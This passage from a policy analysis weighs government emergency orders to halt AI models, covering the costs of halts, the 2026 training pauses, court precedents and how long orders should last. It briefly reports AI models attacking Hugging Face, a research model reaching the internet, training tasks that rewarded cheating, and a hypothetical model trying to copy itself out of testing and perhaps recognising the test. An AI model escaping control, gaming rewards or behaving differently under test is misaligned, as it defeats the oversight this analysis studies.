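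These figures are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the cost depends on whether customers have an alternative. A moratorium on every developer, like the one in the 2024 Center for AI Policy bill, would cost more than separate halts combined, because customers would lose the alternatives too.

The developer could lose more than sales. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI has committed to spending around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, and in early December it was still struggling to close a funding round. Such a company could lose its investors over a 45-day order that it could otherwise survive. Shareholders would bear most of that loss, but if the company collapsed, its customers and the public would also lose a competitor in the market.

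### What the 2026 pauses cost

The companies' pauses are the best available evidence on the cost of stopping training, though their accounts give no dollar figures. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the pause on August 18, says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

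The largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, and on September 1 OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments. Work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, and that overhead continues long after the pause.

After Anthropic's models broke into real systems during testing, the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model trains) for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most training had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring software. In the spring, before those incidents came to light, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security,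 reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Even at $1 million a year each, 150 engineers cost less than $40 million over three months, so the delayed features probably cost more.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay of at least six weeks, which moved pretraining, the first stage of building a new model, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that it did not affect models already on sale. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

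OpenAI's revenue provides no evidence that its pauses hurt sales. Annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, but the Journal's sources blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. In any case, a training pause would affect revenue only later, when the delayed model would have gone on sale.

An order would probably cost more than these pauses did, because both companies chose when to stop and which work to continue, and they could use the spare chips for other work. Leaving a cluster the size of Calder's completely idle for two weeks would have cost about $100 million. Both companies also kept selling their existing models. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models is the closest example of a forced stop to sales, but it lasted only eighteen days and covered two products.

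The pauses also don't prove that developers will stop early enough on their own. A developer bears the whole private cost of stopping but only part of the harm from a disaster. If a disaster did $1 trillion of damage and the developer could pay at most $20 billion of it, giving up $8 billion in sales would be in its financial interest only if the chance of disaster exceeded 80%. If it had to count all the damage, the threshold would be 1.6%. Its staff may care about much more than money, and both companies' behavior suggests that they do, but the gap between those thresholds is the main economic reason to give the decision to someone else.

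### Learning while the model is stopped

The formula assumes that officials decide once and learn nothing afterwards, but in practice they can learn more by waiting. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and a 30% chance that such a flaw would cause a trillion-dollar disaster within 45 days. Then p is 3%, which is enough to justify the $8 billion halt. But engineers might be able to find out in three days whether the flaw exists. The table assumes that the danger is spread evenly over the 45 days and that a halt prevents half the harm.

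| Choice | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt for 45 days without checking | $15.0 billion | $8.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Check for three days, then halt only if the flaw is real | $14.0 billion | $0.7 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Halt for three days while checking, then continue only if the flaw is real | $15.0 billion | $1.3 billion | $13.7 billion |

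Checking for a flaw matters far more than whether officials halt before or after they check. Halting first is better here by about half a billion dollars, but checking first would be better if the chance of a flaw were below about 5%. A halt without an investigation produces none of this benefit.

The pauses of 2026 did produce useful information. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks that rewarded cheating and tasks that were broken. It restored the affected environments only after fixing them. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model reached the internet through a configuration error, and had teams of AI agents try to escape its systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents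 found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems and resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause.

Eleven days was long enough to find and repair weaknesses that the July and August work had missed. That supports short halts, but OpenAI's engineers had good reason to cooperate with their own company's pause, while engineers under a government order might spend the same days preparing for a hearing.

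### How companies and officials respond to halts

If a rival's model can do the same harm as the halted one, customers who want to misuse a model can switch to it, which lowers e. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly argues that a laboratory that pauses voluntarily on its own falls behind commercially without achieving its safety aims. The report therefore recommends that laboratories in several countries pause together, with verification. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

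This objection is much weaker when the danger lies in one developer's own systems. If Calder's model is about to escape from Calder's network, halting the model prevents the escape whatever other laboratories do.

False alarms make later orders harder to enforce. After a dozen halts with no disaster, judges would trust officials less and developers would contest every order. The public would probably take the lack of disasters as proof that the regulator was wrong, even though correct use of the formula produces that result. Officials can reduce the damage by publishing the estimated probability with each order, because a 3% forecast does not look wrong when nothing happens.

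Harsh orders can also make late halts more common by discouraging developers from reporting problems. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House in August that it was delaying Astra, and it has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. If it had expected an order costing $8 billion to follow each disclosure, it would have had a strong reason to say less. Penalties for concealment help when evidence exists, but a developer can avoid running the tests that would produce it. Officials could encourage reporting by starting with a narrow restriction when a developer reports its own problem.

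Officials have their own reasons to prefer one mistake to the other. If the Food and Drug Administration approves a harmful drug, the victims are easy to find, but patients dying while they wait for a good drug rarely know that the delay is to blame. Regulators in that position tend to be too cautious. An AI regulator may face the opposite pressure at first, because millions of users would notice a mistaken halt the same day, while the harm from a late halt would go unnoticed until it happened.

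WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax and has asked when the leaders of an industry ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A commerce secretary under him would probably fear a mistaken halt more than a late one, until the first catastrophe reversed the pressure.

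### The argument for precaution

The formula gives a dollar of permanent harm the same weight as a dollar of repairable damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators should not weigh the two equally, and that society should pay something extra to keep its options open when a harm is irreversible and better information is on its way. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had made the underlying point in 1974 about building on wild land, which a government can put off until next year but cannot undo.

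For AI, this argument applies most clearly to publishing a model's weights, which nobody can undo. It applies less to a model that stays on the developer's servers, provided the harm builds slowly enough.

Sunstein also argued that when officials cannot put probabilities on a catastrophe, they may sometimes be right to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Nassim Taleb and his co-authors went further in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay protection against serious harm. They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when the possible loss is total, because a society that repeatedly takes a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. A 1% chance of ruin each year becomes a 63% chance over a century.

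*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, gives a reason for precaution that should appeal to the AI industry. Waiting until threats fully materialize could lead to a disaster and then a public backlash like the one that set back nuclear power for decades after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The cost of a late halt would then include years of lost AI progress. The paper also warns against blunt rules and policies based only on speculative fears, and prefers giving the government better information and more practice at responding to incidents. In the formula, these measures would improve the estimate of p and raise e.

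In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei describes safety measures as insurance and suggests accepting 9% economic growth instead of 10% to protect against AI's risks. One percentage point of American output is about $300 billion a year, as much revenue as the developer above would lose in nearly forty full halts. Amodei was talking about safety measures in general, so he might well reject many of those halts. A commenter doubted the comparison itself, citing a 2014 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that material progress must eventually reach a limit. If that is right, slower growth mostly means reaching the limit later, and it costs less than it appears to.

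### The argument against it

Sunstein is also a leading critic of the strong precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that it forbids every option, including regulation, because each carries some risk of serious harm. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people become safer largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so a regulator that prevents every risky trial also prevents discoveries that would save lives.

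Extinction is the hardest case for the formula. If officials value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, roughly what American agencies use for their own citizens, the formula justifies the $8 billion halt when the probability of extinction is about one in five million. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so an official could justify halting any model this way. The developer could use the same arithmetic to argue that the halt would help a less careful rival and raise the chance of extinction by one in four million, and neither claim could be checked. Precaution is more useful once officials have specific evidence of how a model could cause the catastrophe. It can then justify acting on a lower probability, or choosing a stronger measure than the expected costs alone would support.

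Mistaken halts can also kill people. Suppose hospitals use a model to catch drug errors, and it prevents two deaths a day. If they had no replacement, halting it for 45 days would lead to 90 deaths. Suppose the halt would also prevent half the deaths in a possible disaster that would otherwise kill 10,000 people. The halt would then save more lives than it lost only if the chance of the disaster were above 1.8%. This version of the calculation needs no dollar value for a life, and officials could easily do it for a model with known medical uses.

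Cybersecurity is a more immediate example, because the abilities that make a model dangerous also make it useful to defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws during a test on V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and that OpenAI was reporting them to V8's maintainers. The company also admits that Astra's safeguards will sometimes stop legitimate work, including defense. A full halt would stop all legitimate work with Astra, while attackers using other models would continue. Officials could avoid much of this loss by exempting vetted defenders, as Commerce eventually did for Mythos 5 in June. An exemption is riskier if the fear is that the model will act on its own, since it could do so while working for a defender.

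A halt could also weaken the United States against foreign competitors, but the harm depends mainly on how long the order lasts. A rival six months behind would still be more than four months behind after a 45-day order. If repeated renewals kept the model off the market for more than a year, the rival would have time to take the lead.

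## How long should an order last, and how soon must it be reviewed?

The US Constitution doesn't set a number of days for an emergency order or for its review. The Supreme Court has rejected a 15-day suspension because state law did not guarantee a prompt hearing, and upheld another in which the decision could take 90 days. Under those rulings, the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order would probably survive. But the official who issued an order can usually renew it, so an expiry date limits officials less than it appears to. The Energy Department has renewed an order six times to keep one Michigan coal plant open.

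### The racehorse trainer and the bank president

John Barchi trained harness racehorses in New York. In June 1976 his horse Be Alert finished second in a race, and a urine test found a drug. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but a racing official suspended his licence for 15 days. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing. The tester's report gave probable cause to believe that someone had drugged the horse, and state rules presumed that the trainer was at least negligent. Before the suspension, Barchi also had 16 days to give investigators his side.

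Barchi won because state law set no deadline for a hearing after the suspension, gave the racing board another 30 days to decide, and kept the suspension in force throughout. He could easily have served all 15 days before the state had to prove anything. The Court required a hearing that would begin and end "without appreciable delay". Justice Brennan's concurrence, which three other justices joined, called for a full hearing either before the suspension or immediately after it.

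In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a suspension. The FDIC had suspended the president of a small bank the month after a federal grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the agency. The law gave the FDIC 30 days from his request to hold a hearing and another 60 to decide.

Mallen's suspension would last until the criminal case ended, so a decision on day 90 could still give him his job back, whereas Barchi's penalty would have been over by then. A grand jury independent of the FDIC had also found probable cause. The Court added that the indictment had done most of the damage to Mallen's reputation, and that a rushed decision might hurt him, since an agency in doubt would probably leave the suspension in place. It told judges to weigh the harm delay does to the suspended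 person, the government's reason for the delay, and the chance that the first decision was wrong.

The FRONTIER Act allows 30 days from the developer's request for both the hearing and the decision, a third of the time allowed in *Mallen*. But no grand jury would have checked the Secretary of Commerce's evidence, as one had in *Mallen*. A developer that got its decision on day 33 would already have been halted for most of the order's 45 days, much as Barchi would have served most of his suspension. Commerce could answer that the hearing still matters because a 90-day final order may follow. That answer is probably good enough, but it would be stronger if the developer's licensed auditor had first referred the danger to Commerce, because someone outside the government would then have made a finding.

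The AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because the government never has to prove its case at a hearing. A court might uphold the bill by treating quick review in the D.C. Circuit as the hearing, if the judges there were willing to examine the evidence themselves.

### Existing time limits

Other American emergency orders have very different time limits. In the table, the Commerce Department uses a temporary denial order to suspend a company's export privileges, and section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order power plants to run in an emergency.

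| Order | First period | Renewal | First chance of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's temporary restraining order, issued without notice | 14 days | Up to 14 more for good cause; longer if the other side agrees | Request to lift it, on two days' notice |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) trading suspension | 10 business days | Not on the same facts | Petition to the SEC, with no deadline for an answer |
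| Temporary denial order | 180 days | 180 days at a time, or up to a year for a continuing pattern of violations | Administrative law judge's recommendation within 10 working days of an appeal |
| Section 202(c) order | 90 days if it may conflict with environmental law; otherwise no fixed limit | 90 days at a time | Request to the department; after 30 days' silence, a court |
| FRONTIER Act | 45 days, then a final order of up to 90 | 90 days at a time | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request |
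| AI Kill Switch Act | No end date | Not needed | Reconsideration within five days, or the D.C. Circuit |

From November 1973 to January 1975, the SEC kept trading in Canadian Javelin shares suspended by issuing one order after another, each for the ten-day maximum. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not renew a suspension this way based on a single set of circumstances. For a longer suspension, it had to use a procedure with notice and a hearing.

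The other agencies in the table face no such rule. Commerce first denied export privileges to the Iranian airline Mahan Air for 180 days in March 2008, and has kept renewing the order since. Similarly, a national emergency ends after a year under a 1976 law unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 more than 40 times. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as President Trump did in 2019 over the emergency at the Mexican border.

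### Seven orders for one coal plant

Consumers Energy planned to close its J.H. Campbell plant on May 31, 2025, and state officials and the regional grid operator had approved the closure. Eight days before that date, Energy Secretary Chris Wright declared an emergency shortage of electricity in the Midwest and ordered the plant to keep running. The table lists his orders alongside the challenges to them.

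| Order | Issued | What happened while it was in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 23, 2025 | Objectors asked the department to reconsider |
| 2 | August 20, 2025 | The department answered the objections to order 1 on September 8 |
| 3 | November 2025 | The department answered the objections to order 2 on January 21, 2026 |
| 4 | February 17, 2026 | Judges heard the case about order 1 on May 15 |
| 5 | May 19, 2026 | Objectors asked the department to reconsider again |
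| 6 | August 14, 2026 | The court vacated order 1 on September 11 |
| 7 | November 13, 2026 | The department was waiting to learn whether the full court would rehear the case |

The department's reviews consistently lagged behind its orders. The first order had already expired when the department published its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025). The answer on the second order took 154 days, and by then the third was two months old. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, filed a request of about 90 pages against the fourth order and another against the fifth.

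The D.C. Circuit ruled 476 days after the first order. The three judges unanimously called the power "a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). They also warned that the department's reading of "emergency" invited frequent federal interventions, as Howland (2026) reported in *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*. But the case concerned the first order, as S&P Global had reported in May, so the company kept obeying the sixth, and two months later Wright issued the seventh.

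CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* treats the department's action as disobedience. The department maintains that the judges were wrong, and a request for rehearing normally keeps an appeals court's ruling from taking formal effect. The seventh order runs to February 12, 2027, according to FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available*. By then the plant will have run for 630 days under an emergency power with a 90-day limit.

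The department can defend its orders on the merits. It points out that Campbell supplied more than 650 megawatts every day during the winter storms of January 2026. It also says the orders for coal plants probably saved hundreds of lives, but it has published little to support this. Running Campbell had cost more than $300 million by November, according to Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026).

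An AI developer would probably fare somewhat better than Campbell's opponents. Electricity customers pay most of the Campbell plant's costs, so its owner had little reason to sue. A halted developer would bear its own losses and go to court as soon as the law allowed. But the FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for the court's ruling, and if a judge took six months to rule on a final order, the order would already have expired. Congress could fix this by making a challenge to one order apply automatically to every renewal, so a developer would not have to start again each time.

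### What would make a renewal a real decision

The FRONTIER Act's requirement of a new finding at each renewal is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because Wright also made a new determination each time he renewed the Campbell orders. The public interest organizations opposing those orders complained that the fifth "largely parrots the prior orders it renews". The seventh, however, cited a new report on the January storms.

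The rule in *Sloan*, which requires new facts for each renewal, would be stricter but would suit AI badly. A halted model's weights do not change, so if it was dangerous on day 1 it is just as dangerous on day 90, yet without new facts it would go back on sale. A better rule would let officials renew an order only if they had run tests since the last one and reported which tests they ran, the results, and what they expected to learn in the next period.

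Congress could also raise the standard of proof over time, because the government will have had longer to investigate. The Secretary might need adequate evidence for a provisional order, then have to show at the first renewal that the danger was more likely than not to be as great as claimed. Raising the standard again to clear and convincing evidence seems too strict, because a halt could still be right even if officials were never more than fairly sure that a model had a 2% chance of helping to cause mass deaths.

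Changing who decides on renewals probably matters more than how long an order lasts or how soon it is reviewed. An official who declines to renew their own order nearly admits that it was a mistake, and will take the blame if something goes wrong. Wright signed all the Campbell orders, and Commerce decides its own requests to renew temporary denial orders. At the oral argument, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what stopped section 202(c) from giving "carte blanche" to "a very interested energy secretary", according to Utility Dive. The government's lawyer answered that an order needed substantial evidence matching its scope, but conceded that the statute was open-ended. If the Secretary of Commerce could renew a halt once, and only somebody outside the department could renew it again, someone new would review a weak case within a few months.

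Publishing orders supports the other safeguards. Because the department had published all its orders, the Campbell objectors could show that the fifth repeated the earlier ones. The FRONTIER Act's publication rule would allow the same comparison, except with the provisional order.

### How fast testers could get an answer

How long a first order should last depends on how long it takes to find out whether the model is dangerous. Marlow 3, for example, gave testers instructions for attacking grid software in 6 of 50 attempts, but Marlow disputes that the instructions would work.

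Commerce's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could repeat the prompts with Marlow's engineers watching. Six in 50 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 24%. A thousand attempts would take a day or two and narrow that to within about two percentage points. Engineers who know grid equipment would then have to try the instructions on spare hardware. The Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory does this kind of work, and a week seems a reasonable guess if the hardware is available. The same engineers could check whether published manuals or rival models give the same help, because the FRONTIER Act excludes information that people can get elsewhere.

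If the instructions did work, Marlow would need time to build a filter and the testers would need time to attack it. Anthropic trained its new classifier and had its models released within 18 days of the June order. Marlow might therefore need three or four weeks, which would include little time for arguments about the results. A provisional order of 45 days is somewhat generous for a case like this, and 14 days would be too short.

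Calder Labs' unfinished model, which tried to copy itself out of its test environment in 3 of 20 trials, is a harder case. If evaluators removed the password they had left in a file and saw no attempts in 20 new trials, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% would take about 300 trials without an attempt. Calder could finish those within days by running many copies at once, but the result would not explain the first three attempts, and the model might have recognized the test. METR's investigators needed about a month to report on the Hugging Face attack, which had already happened. Predicting what a half-trained model will do could take much longer, and some questions may be impossible to answer by any deadline.

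### When the answer is still unclear on the last day

Officials will sometimes reach the last day of an order without knowing whether the danger is real. If they can only choose between a full halt and a full release, a cautious official will renew the halt, and the Supreme Court in *Mallen* saw nothing wrong with an agency leaving a suspension in place when in doubt. A partial order is a better default. Marlow could reopen if it blocked questions about grid software and opened its logs to inspectors. Calder could resume training on a cluster with no internet connection and test each checkpoint. For the large developer in the cost comparison, a full halt cost fifty times as much as a narrow restriction, so evidence too weak to justify the halt could still justify the restriction.

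The length of an order should also depend on why officials are still uncertain. A developer that knows the order will end on day 45 could gain by handing over its records slowly, so the 45 days should not include any on which the developer withholds access that officials have requested in writing. Delay by the government should not extend the order.

If an order expires automatically, a model can restart even though nobody has decided that it is safe. Officials might miss the expiry date because of a government shutdown or a vacant post. Under the FRONTIER Act this mistake would be hard to fix, because Commerce could rarely issue a second provisional order. The Mine Act avoids the problem by keeping an inspector's order in force until someone finds that the danger is gone. That works for a mine, where an inspector can check whether the gas has cleared, but it could ban a model permanently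 because nobody may ever be able to show that the danger is gone.

Officials who want to renew an order seldom forget to. The seventh Campbell order took effect the day after the sixth ended. A short grace period, perhaps three days after the developer warns that the order is about to lapse, would cover most honest mistakes. The greater danger is that a correct order lapses because officials could not prove their case in time. This is usually tolerable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, since officials can monitor the model and act again if new evidence appears.

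No later order could undo the publication of a model's weights, so a ban on publication should stay in force until somebody outside the department has ruled on it, even if the rest of the order lapses. Most developers that sell access to a model would lose little from this. For a company whose business depends on releasing weights, the ban is close to a full halt, so the ruling would need a deadline as short as the one for any other halt.

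## Should a court or an agency give the first order?

An agency could probably halt a model a few hours sooner than a court, but a court would usually hear the developer's side weeks sooner. Congress could get most of both advantages by letting an agency give the first order and having that order expire automatically unless a judge confirms it within days. Neither House bill works this way. Some older safety laws don't let officials issue emergency orders themselves, only ask a judge for one.

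### One emergency, two routes

Suppose that at 8 a.m. on a Wednesday, federal testers confirm that Marlow 3's instructions for attacking grid software work on real equipment. The FBI has also found unidentified people online who plan to use the instructions that weekend. The table compares a Commerce Department order under the FRONTIER Act with a court order under an imaginary statute that lets the government sue over the same danger. The times on Wednesday are invented and assume that everyone acts quickly.

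| Time | Agency order | Court order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Commerce drafts the order and its reasons for giving no notice | Testers and an FBI agent write sworn statements while government lawyers draft a complaint |
| 1 p.m. | The Secretary signs and serves the order, which takes effect | Lawyers are still drafting |
| 3 p.m. | Marlow's engineers have switched the model off | Lawyers file the complaint and ask for a temporary restraining order |
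| 5 p.m. | | A judge questions the government's lawyer |
| 7 p.m. | | The judge signs the order and the government serves it |
| 9 p.m. | | Marlow's engineers have switched the model off |
| Day 14 | No hearing required yet | The order expires unless the judge has extended it or replaced it after hearing both sides |
| Day 33 | Deadline for Commerce's decision, if Marlow asked for a hearing on day 3 | |

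Six hours hardly matter if an attack is planned for the weekend, but they would matter a great deal if Marlow 3 were already copying itself to outside servers.

Going to court also makes officials put their factual claims on record. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in Elias, Muller and colleagues' *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (2026), lets a judge issue a restraining order without notice only if a sworn statement or complaint clearly shows that immediate and irreparable harm will occur before the other side can be heard. The government's lawyer must certify in writing any efforts to notify Marlow and explain why the court should not require notice. The order must state the hour of issue, why the harm is irreparable and exactly which acts it forbids. The next hearing takes priority over nearly everything else on the judge's calendar, and if the government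 does not press its case there, the judge must dissolve the order.

The FRONTIER Act would also require the Secretary to give written reasons for skipping notice, but not under oath. People usually check their facts before swearing to them, because they know they could be prosecuted for perjury.

### What the judge would have to believe

To keep Marlow 3 offline until the end of the case, the government would need a preliminary injunction. The usual test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that anyone seeking such an order must show that they will probably win the case, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order serves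 the public interest. The Court said a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough, and it ruled for the Navy.

This test works badly for AI emergencies. An $8 billion halt can be worth its cost if it averts a 2% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, but a harm with a 2% chance of happening is not probable. A judge might treat exposure to the risk as the harm, but the government could not count on that.

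When a statute authorized the government to seek an injunction, many judges used to ask little more than whether the defendant was breaking the law, and presumed the harm. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the ordinary test applies unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The FRONTIER Act sets a different test, but only for enforcing an order that Commerce has already issued. A law that required officials to go to court first would need its own test, under which the judge would ask whether the evidence showed a serious enough risk, rather than whether disaster was likely.

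The government would also need a law to sue under. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court let the government stop a railway strike without a specific statute, but relying on that case to shut down an AI model would be risky.

### Safety laws that require a judge

Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, passed in 1972, covers products that present an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must sue in a federal district court, which can order a recall, refunds or any other relief necessary to protect the public, according to the U.S. Code. The commission does not have to compare the costs and benefits of that relief before it sues.

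The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has hardly ever used the power. The suit it brought on July 22, 2026, was its first since 1987, according to Arnold & Porter's *A New Era in CPSC Enforcement* (2026). The suit concerns Lakkzoom immersion heaters, which are used in baths and pools. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Declaratory and Ancillary Relief* (2026) counts more than 98,000 heaters sold and at least 235 fire-related incidents since December 2022. In one laboratory test, flames escaped 59 seconds after testers plugged in a dry heater. Similarly priced heaters with an automatic cut-off did not catch fire.

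The first reports of fires came more than three years before the suit. The need for a judge probably explains little of that delay, since the commission could have filed as soon as it had the evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency can suspend a pesticide without a judge, yet it went almost forty years between emergency suspensions. An agency's willingness to act may matter more than whether it needs a judge. CPSC (2026) has now set up a task force to find more section 12 cases. The heater's manufacturer and seller are based in China, and Arnold & Porter doubt that a court order would have much practical effect if neither has a presence in the United States. An agency order would have the same problem.

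Once the government files, a court can move quickly. In 2015, the government asked a federal judge to stop Zen Magnets from selling small, powerful magnets that were subject to a recall. The judge held a half-day hearing on May 11, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *USA v. Zen Magnets, LLC et al* (2015), and granted an injunction three days later. But showing that a product is subject to a recall is much easier than showing that a model could cause a blackout.

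Workplace inspectors also depend on judges. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger tells the workers and the employer and recommends that the Secretary of Labor go to court, since only a judge can order people out. A restraining order issued without notice lasts at most five days, instead of the usual 14, according to OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*. The U.S. Code's *Imminent hazards* similarly lets the Environmental Protection Agency sue over an imminently hazardous chemical.

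GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, warned in 1990 that employers could put off fixing an imminent danger while the federal workplace safety agency sought a court order. But the agency had about 800 inspectors for almost 3.6 million employers, so workers probably lost more time waiting for an inspector than for a judge. Mine inspectors could already clear a dangerous area themselves, and at least eight states had similar authority over workplaces, according to GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* (1992). A reform bill in Congress at the time would still have required a court order but added large fines for employers who neither fixed the hazard nor removed their workers. An AI law could do the same. If a developer ignored an official warning and then lost in court, it would be fined for the days in between.

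Section 13 also lets workers who may be injured sue to make the Secretary seek a halt in court if the Secretary "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to do so. In its *Post-Hearing Brief and Response to Motion to Dismiss* (2020), Justice at Work tried to use this clause for workers at a Pennsylvania meat plant during the Covid pandemic. The judge dismissed the case in 2021, holding that workers could sue only after an inspector had recommended action and the Secretary had refused. Even that narrow right to sue would go further than the FRONTIER Act, under which nobody could sue if the Secretary ignored an auditor's referral.

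### What state attorneys general can ask for

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closest to creating a state power to halt AI training or deployment. Before training a large model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down completely. The attorney general could have sued over a violation and asked a court for an injunction, apparently before anyone was hurt.

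The laws that followed mostly require disclosure. Under California's SB 53, passed in 2025, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no express power to ask a judge to stop a model. New York legislators passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law dropped the ban and largely follows California's approach. Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports. A judge could order a developer to file a missing report, but the order would not stop the model.

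Attorneys general can also go to court under general laws. California's attorney general can seek an injunction against any unlawful business practice, and New York's can, on five days' notice, seek one against repeated illegal acts. Either would have to identify a law that the developer was breaking. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would stop states from enforcing new duties on developers about risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but would not affect generally applicable laws. If it passed, attorneys general might have to rely mainly on those laws to act against a dangerous model.

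### Expertise, neutrality and politics

Supporters of agency orders argue that judges don't understand AI, a problem that matters less on the first day than a few weeks later. On the first day, the testers who examined Marlow 3 can put their findings in a sworn statement as easily as in a memorandum, and the Secretary of Commerce who signs an agency order is also unlikely to be an engineer. A few weeks later, the court or agency has to choose between rival tests. A department can have its own staff repeat them, while a judge with hundreds of other cases has to rely on the two sides' experts or appoint one.

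Secrecy doesn't clearly favor either route, since judges can seal a file and question a witness in private.

Supporters of court orders argue mainly that judges are neutral, but a judge who hears only the government rarely refuses. The secret federal court that approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists turned down about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its presiding judge told the Senate in 2013 that the figure was misleading, because the court had required substantive changes to about a quarter of the requests in a recent three-month period. Review by a judge apparently improves the government's applications even though it seldom stops them. A judge asked to halt Marlow 3 might similarly limit the order to questions about grid software.

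The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the best argument for involving a judge early. A government official would have had to swear to what the Amazon report showed, and the judge could have asked why models with similar abilities were still on sale. But courts can be political too, and if the law let the government sue anywhere, officials could look for a friendly judge. Sending every case to one court that assigns its judges at random, as the federal district court in Washington generally does, would remove most of that choice.

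### What the Supreme Court has changed

Three recent rulings weaken agencies, but none stops Congress from giving an agency the power to halt a model. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A judge reviewing a FRONTIER Act order would therefore decide independently whether an "impending" risk can include a catastrophe several years away. The judge would still defer to Commerce's findings about what the model can do.

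The Securities and Exchange Commission fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury. The ruling probably does not affect halt orders, because they do not demand money. But the AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security impose fines without going to court, and a company would cite *Jarkesy* to challenge them. The department could reply that in *Atlas Roofing* (1977) the Court allowed an agency to fine employers under new workplace safety rules, which had no equivalent in older private lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem because the Attorney General would have to sue for penalties.

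*Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023) lets some companies challenge an agency's structure in court before the agency has finished its case against them. The Supreme Court allowed this because a later appeal could not undo the harm of going through an unlawful proceeding. The FRONTIER Act's exception for constitutional claims closely follows that ruling. The exception does not help a developer who accepts that the statute is valid but disputes the evidence.

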